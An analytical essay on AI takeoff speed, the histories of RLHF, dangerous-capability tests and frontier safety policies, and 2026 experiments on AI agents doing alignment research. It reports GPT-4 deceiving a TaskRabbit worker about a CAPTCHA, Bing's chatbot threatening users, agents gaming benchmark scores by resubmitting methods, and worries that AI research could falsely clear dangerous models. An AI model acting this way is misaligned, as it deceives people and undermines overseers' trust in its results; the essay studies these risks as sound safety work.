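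A ten-year takeoff would leave ample time for all of these responses, and for governments to correct their mistakes. In a three-month takeoff, the companies' first repairs would come in time, but OpenAI's first repairs failed in September. The accord would come with about two weeks left. Institutes and binding laws would have to exist beforehand, because creating them would take too long.

Pausing would also be harder in a short takeoff. Two weeks is less than half a percent of a ten-year takeoff but about 15% of a three-month one, so a company that paused would lose far more ground to its rivals. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that accepted a two-week pause in August 2026 might refuse the same pause when pausing could decide who builds the first overwhelmingly powerful AI.

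AI could speed up some responses. OpenAI used agents to find weaknesses in its defences, and Claude is helping Anthropic write secure software to replace code from other suppliers. Stronger models might do such repairs in hours. They would do less to shorten a debate in Congress or a negotiation with China, so a faster AI transition would probably leave law and diplomacy more neglected than company security.

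## Histories of three kinds of safety work that companies took up

The companies that tightened their controls in 2026 could draw on methods and organisations that safety researchers had spent years building. To estimate how much these researchers sped up or improved such work, we can trace how it began and who else was close to doing it.

### Training on human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Then they ask people to compare its answers, and train a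 second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model by trial and error until it gives answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which might otherwise drift into nonsense that happens to score well.

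The idea is older than the safety field's interest in it. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a system called TAMER that learned from people's scores of its actions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and others. They claimed only the scale as new. The earlier work had dealt with small problems, such as controlling something with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots with dozens. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. About an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

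*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to language models at OpenAI, training a version of GPT-2 to write in a chosen style and summarise articles. In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), at universities in Germany and Israel, reported using much the same method for summaries in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They were trying to improve summaries, not to make AI safe. The usual automatic score counts the word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person, and they found that people did not consider more than half of the high-scoring summaries good. So they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries, and got their best results with the formula above.

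This is about the closest AI safety has come to an independent discovery like Scheele's and Priestley's of oxygen. Ziegler and colleagues called the other paper concurrent work, and also cited groups that had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. One of those groups was the source of their penalty for straying from the original model. OpenAI's advantage was again mostly scale, with 60,000 human judgements for summarisation and a larger model that it could retrain in full.

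Companies adopted RLHF quickly once it made their products better. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic was already using RLHF for early versions of Claude, and Meta used it for Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Lambert also lists Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI among later users, and describes RLHF as now just one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

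### Would someone else have done it?

In January 2023, Christiano defended the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had meant it as a first step towards methods such as debate, which also train AI on costly human judgements. He wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so few were interested in its deeper problems. He also argued that building the simple version would let people study how it failed.

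Christiano's critics thought RLHF had made chatbots profitable and so hastened dangerous AI. He replied that imitating good human-written answers worked nearly as well, and that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it.

One commenter said this reply led to a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by speeding up capabilities. (Wei Dai's argument about legible problems extends this worry to much other safety work.) Christiano rejected both halves. He said that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect anything has. He added that even if nobody else would have done the work, the harm still has to be weighed against the good.

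He was right that the dilemma fails as stated. Replaceability shrinks both the harm and the benefit, so it can't by itself determine which is larger, but it need not shrink them equally. Christiano said the argument he found most compelling against his impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size of those they turned out to need. A head start on RLHF helps safety less if the follow-up research has to wait for a bigger model anyway, while a company can sell a better chatbot immediately.

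The work also seems to have taken a different form. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences, and suspected that the people judging them took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They warned that testing a model with the same judges who had trained it was "perilous". A team that only wanted better summaries might have noticed the problem too, but would have had less reason to treat it as a warning about more capable systems.

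Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone else who would have done it. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's 2019 work used an algorithm he had helped invent. Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done "this or something else equally good". Schulman's account partly supports this. He told the podcaster Patel in 2024 that he had redirected his team after GPT-3. He also said that developers could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning by having people edit the model's answers and retraining it on them over several rounds, though this would have taken real work. Google had chatbots by then too, but Schulman thought of them as more for fun than for use.

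A different commenter, who thought ChatGPT had set off an AI race between Google and Microsoft, found this example unconvincing because Schulman worked at the company where Christiano's team had already built the tools. Schulman also seemed to care about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI. (In 2024 he did move to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment.) Apart from Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people from OpenAI, the commenter knew of no capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But DeepMind trained two systems this way in 2022. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger language-model effort in 2018, had since moved to DeepMind and worked on both, so DeepMind's work hardly counts as independent discovery.

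The commenter also recalled that, in the years before ChatGPT, people working on RLHF said it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano denied ever having thought that. Researchers' recollections are weak evidence either way, because they have an incentive to call their work irreplaceable when raising money for it and replaceable when blamed for its effects.

Comparisons between models are inconclusive. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated examples and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. The two versions may also have differed in other ways. The commenter's best counterexample was the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which threatened and insulted users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives were much worse at preventing embarrassing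 behaviour. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF didn't share some of its faults.

Their estimates of the harm were closer than you might expect from their argument. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the commenter guessed 8 to 16. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of that, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano put his own contribution from 2017 to 2020, including his part in early language models, at a few days.

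The dates allow a rough estimate of the head start. Irving's team began in 2018, and by 2020 the method seemed to Christiano ready for products. If Schulman's team had started from nothing after GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and had also needed two years, the research would have arrived about two years late, in mid-2022. But OpenAI didn't put RLHF into its main products until January 2022, so those products would have been only about six months late, and ChatGPT might have appeared on time. Better models could have made the work quicker, and the lack of the 2017 paper could have made it slower. On these dates, the early work brought the method forward more for safety researchers than for the companies' customers, which favours Christiano's side of the argument to the extent that the researchers could use the extra time.

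### Tests for dangerous capabilities

After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where Beth Barnes led the evaluations team that later became METR. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the versions of GPT-4 this team tested could not survive on their own by earning money and copying themselves onto computers they rented. In one exercise, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

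People with no connection to this team were asking related questions. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, set software for designing medicines to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it. They reported in 2022 that it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon tested whether an AI agent would plan the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons, and a class at MIT asked chatbots for help starting a pandemic.

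Companies soon built their own teams. Anthropic reported in July 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing its models. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team that October, and in March 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of its Gemini models' ability to persuade, hack, copy themselves and reason about themselves. By then the British and American institutes were also setting up tests, and in November 2024 they published a joint assessment of a Claude model.

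For weapons and hacking, the outsiders were probably just the first to meet a demand that already existed. Governments have worried about both for decades, and OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in GPT-4 across many fields. The best evidence is that the British and American institutes both kept testing models after their governments turned away from the language of AI safety in 2025. Officials who had little sympathy for safety advocates still wanted to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Without the advocates, such tests might have come six months or a year later.

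By contrast, no customer in 2022 was asking for tests of whether a model can escape and support itself, and neither the drug company nor the chemists had looked for anything similar. Companies would surely have started these tests after the break-in at Hugging Face, but that was more than three years after the GPT-4 report. An earlier accident or a curious engineer could have prompted them sooner, so two years is a reasonable guess at the head start, though it could have been much shorter or longer. The deception test is more like these tests than like the weapons tests.

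Company teams have not replaced one thing that outsiders provide, which is a result the company can't quietly shelve.

### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It lists capabilities to watch for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities.

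In May 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Christiano's centre and several universities proposed that tests for extreme risks should guide decisions about training and release. Anthropic published the first full policy in September. It borrowed the idea of rising safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A week later, the evaluations team at Christiano's centre, which Anthropic had thanked for its help, published a general version for other companies.

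| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish policies by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish theirs in the month of the deadline |
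| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish such plans |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |

Companies show little sign of having arrived at these policies independently. The first to publish had staff who helped write the proposal, and the timing of the later policies suggests that those companies were meeting a deadline. The early proposals improved the quality of the policies more than they sped up their arrival. Without them, governments would probably still have asked for something in writing after the alarm of 2023, but it might have been a list of general principles, like those technology companies had been publishing for years, with no thresholds that an outsider could check.

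California's law suggests that voluntary policies made legislation more likely, at least there, because legislators found it easier to require a document that the leading companies already produced. Critics had feared in 2023 that the policies would take the pressure off governments to legislate, which would have offset some of the policies' benefit.

The policies changed some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. But companies were already loosening their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

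Anthropic went further in its rewrite of February 2026. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic had kept its original promise to pause for 29 months and never announced a pause under it. Six months after dropping the promise, the company paused some training because of what its models had done.

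A researcher who helped win that promise in 2023 would have been wrong to count it as permanent. If a company has a 20% chance each year of withdrawing a commitment, the commitment has an 80% chance of lasting one year but only a 33% chance of lasting five, so it protects more against an early danger than a late one. Default effort can lapse in the same way. Someone who left a problem alone in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop if it wasn't solved would have been relying on work that nobody was bound to do.

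Other parts of the policies have lasted. Companies still test for dangerous capabilities, and the law requires large developers in California to keep publishing their plans.

### What such histories leave out

In all three cases, safety researchers contributed mainly by turning a loose or small-scale idea into something a large company could use. The ideas then spread partly because the people working on them moved between organisations. Christiano worked on RLHF, then founded the centre that developed the tests and whose staff helped with the first safety policy. Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 and 2019 papers on human feedback and ran the company that published that policy. Because the three histories share so many people, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They may show what a well-placed group could do in a very small field, which is a poor guide to what one more researcher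 can do among thousands.

The parts of this work that lasted best are also the ones companies had most reason to invent themselves. RLHF makes a product better, and no leading company is likely to give it up. The promise to pause constrained Anthropic and brought it little benefit, so it was unlikely to have come about otherwise and was easy to withdraw. Researchers looking for work that nobody else would do can expect to find often that companies have little reason to keep it. Laws can help with this, as can making a safeguard so easy to maintain that a company saves nothing by dropping it.

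Hindsight makes all of this look more inevitable than it did at the time. The basic approach of training on human feedback had been in print since at least 2012, but nobody had scaled it up before Christiano and his colleagues did. The 2019 paper from Germany and Israel supports the idea that someone else would have thought of it, which is easy to believe now that every large company trains on human feedback. But we also tend to notice the rivals who were close behind a successful line of work and forget how many similar rivals gave up.

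The choice of cases adds a further bias, because companies took up all three. Suppose safety researchers start 20 lines of work, and companies adopt three of them, each two years earlier than they otherwise would have. The average head start across all 20 is about four months. The choice also makes safety work look more replaceable than it is, because companies are most likely to adopt work they already partly wanted. More of the work they ignored would be irreplaceable, though less of it would be useful.

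Debate is the nearest example of safety work that has not become a standard way to train commercial models, though researchers still study it. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with human feedback and go on to debate, and Christiano hoped to have a first version of a related method running on language models by the end of 2018. Lambert divides today's methods into imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and practising on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A count of successes like this one will include debate only if a company adopts it, so it may never include the years that people spent on it.

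It is too early to call it a failure, though. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried human feedback on the language models of the day, and the results weren't promising enough to pursue. A survey of abandoned safety research written that autumn could have included RLHF for language models, which companies later adopted.

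## Experiments on AI systems doing safety research

The replacements in those histories were all people. AI systems could eventually do far more safety work than people have done, but only in scenarios where there is time to use them.

Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety during the ten years before AI can do their jobs, for a total of 20,000 researcher-years. Companies then run 10,000 AI safety researchers, each working ten times as fast as a person, and together they do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. If the first dangerous system is still two years away, the AI researchers will do ten times as much work as people did before them, but if it is one month away, they will do less than half as much as people did. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of human work today is worth about eight times as much in the one-month scenario as in the two-year one, before weighting the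 scenarios by probability.

Forethought explains that the numbers could become so large because, once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford without having to recruit them. But a long period helps only if the systems are good at safety research and people can rely on the results. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about the systems' skill than about their reliability.

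### Failures that a benchmark can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures of small language models, one at a time. The failures included agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, and stating falsehoods despite having the correct information.

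Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw how well it scored on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could also read each other's results. The score on each benchmark was

$$\frac{\text{trained model}-\text{untrained model}}{\text{perfect result}-\text{untrained model}},$$

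so a method that closed half the gap scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

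For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130 in model fees over that time, while a researcher paid $150 an hour for the full eight hours allowed would cost $1,200.

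Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about two and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the ability checks, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the 28 who took part.

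Chen and colleagues instead see evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. The version on Anthropic's site has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title describes the result better because it includes the word "well-characterized".

Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. So the agents may have made new human ideas replaceable, but they still depended on earlier ones.

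Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated audit of the same ten failures to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to measure its success. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and says it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

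AI has also outperformed humans in other experiments on tasks with a clear score. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. An agent running on an older model, GPT-5, did much worse on different scored tasks. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked it to improve on the baselines from five published papers, and it succeeded in 1 of 15 attempts.

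### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

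They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in small experiments, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent.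 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the papers were bad enough that friendlier graders would probably have rejected them too. The more important limitation is that stronger models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

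Even here, people chose the research question. Neither experiment tested whether an AI system would have thought to build the deception test or recognized that it mattered more than another sycophancy benchmark.

### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. These are self-reported, and they cover AI research in general.

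OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

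According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

Outsiders disagree about how much such figures show. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample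 was small.

The companies' figures fit the two experiments fairly well, since agents do much of the building and little of the planning. Checking their work may also become the main bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. If human checking takes a tenth of the time a project takes now, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does everything else instantly. Safety research probably needs more checking than ordinary code.

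### Whether people can trust the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI-run safety research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model that will have far more power once deployed.

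Another difficulty is combining the results of many studies. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. AI researchers that share weights and training data are especially likely to share mistakes.

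Training on human approval could make this worse, because it removes only the errors that people notice. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that ruins a deception test by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model under examination. In most sciences, later experiments eventually correct such errors, but here the correction might come only after a company has deployed the model.

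Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors in safety research will be harder to find than human errors, though they mostly don't measure this. The evidence on honesty so far is mixed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. We can't infer much from either result about a more capable system that has a reason to hide something.

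### What to postpone, do now and buy

One conclusion is that researchers should postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply. The case for postponing is strongest for work on failures that already have good benchmarks. Agents can do this work today, and Anthropic has released the software it used to run them, so they are available even if a fast takeoff starts next year. For work that AI can't do yet, the case depends on how likely AI is to produce an equally good result before anyone needs it.

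The opposite advice applies to whatever must exist before people can rely on AI research. Agents have nothing to optimise for if a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Thousands of AI researchers could later build on the deception test. People also need methods for checking the AI researchers' work before it begins. If they spend the first year of a two-year period deciding whether the researchers are reliable, they lose half of what those researchers could have done, and if the period lasts only a month, they may lose all of it.

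AI may help with this work too. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, every draft the AI reviewers rejected deserved rejection, and a reliable automated reviewer could help train better AI researchers. But both papers were poor, so the reviewers might have rejected good ones as well. And if nobody knows whether an AI system is trustworthy, its own research can't settle the question, so people need an independent way to check.

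Replacing junior researchers with AI could leave too few people able to judge research. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That may be sensible for each project, but interns are also learning to judge research. An internship can therefore be worth funding even when an AI could do the intern's work.

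Funders can also prepare to buy AI labour, which is one reason Forethought advises them to give more weight to medium timelines. At $4 an hour, $100 million would run about 2,900 agents around the clock for a year, not counting the cost of their experiments. But a charity that saves for a large purchase could find that AI companies won't sell what it needs, so it should negotiate access well in advance. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

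### If companies use the labour for capabilities

The companies control most of this labour, and they may use it mainly to build more capable AI. Only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

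A small share of a huge total can still be a lot of research, but that may not help if AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally. If both become ten times as fast, a takeoff that would have taken ten years takes one, and the company does the same amount of safety research during it as it would have done without AI. Legislators and the people checking the results have a tenth of the time. The earlier calculation, in which AI researchers did ten times as much as people had done, assumed that the two-year period would not get shorter.

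Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

Restricting one kind of capabilities work doesn't automatically free computing power for safety work. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to those models fell by 59% over the following week, but an increase in GPUs for other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI expects computing power to move to other research uses whenever new controls take effect.

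The objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the number of AI researchers. It is weaker where a fix costs a few hundred dollars and improves a product. A company in a close race has much less reason to use months of computing power investigating a hidden danger that may not exist, or to wait while people check whether its AI researchers missed one. An outside funder could pay for some of that research, but only the company or a government can delay the next model until the results are in.
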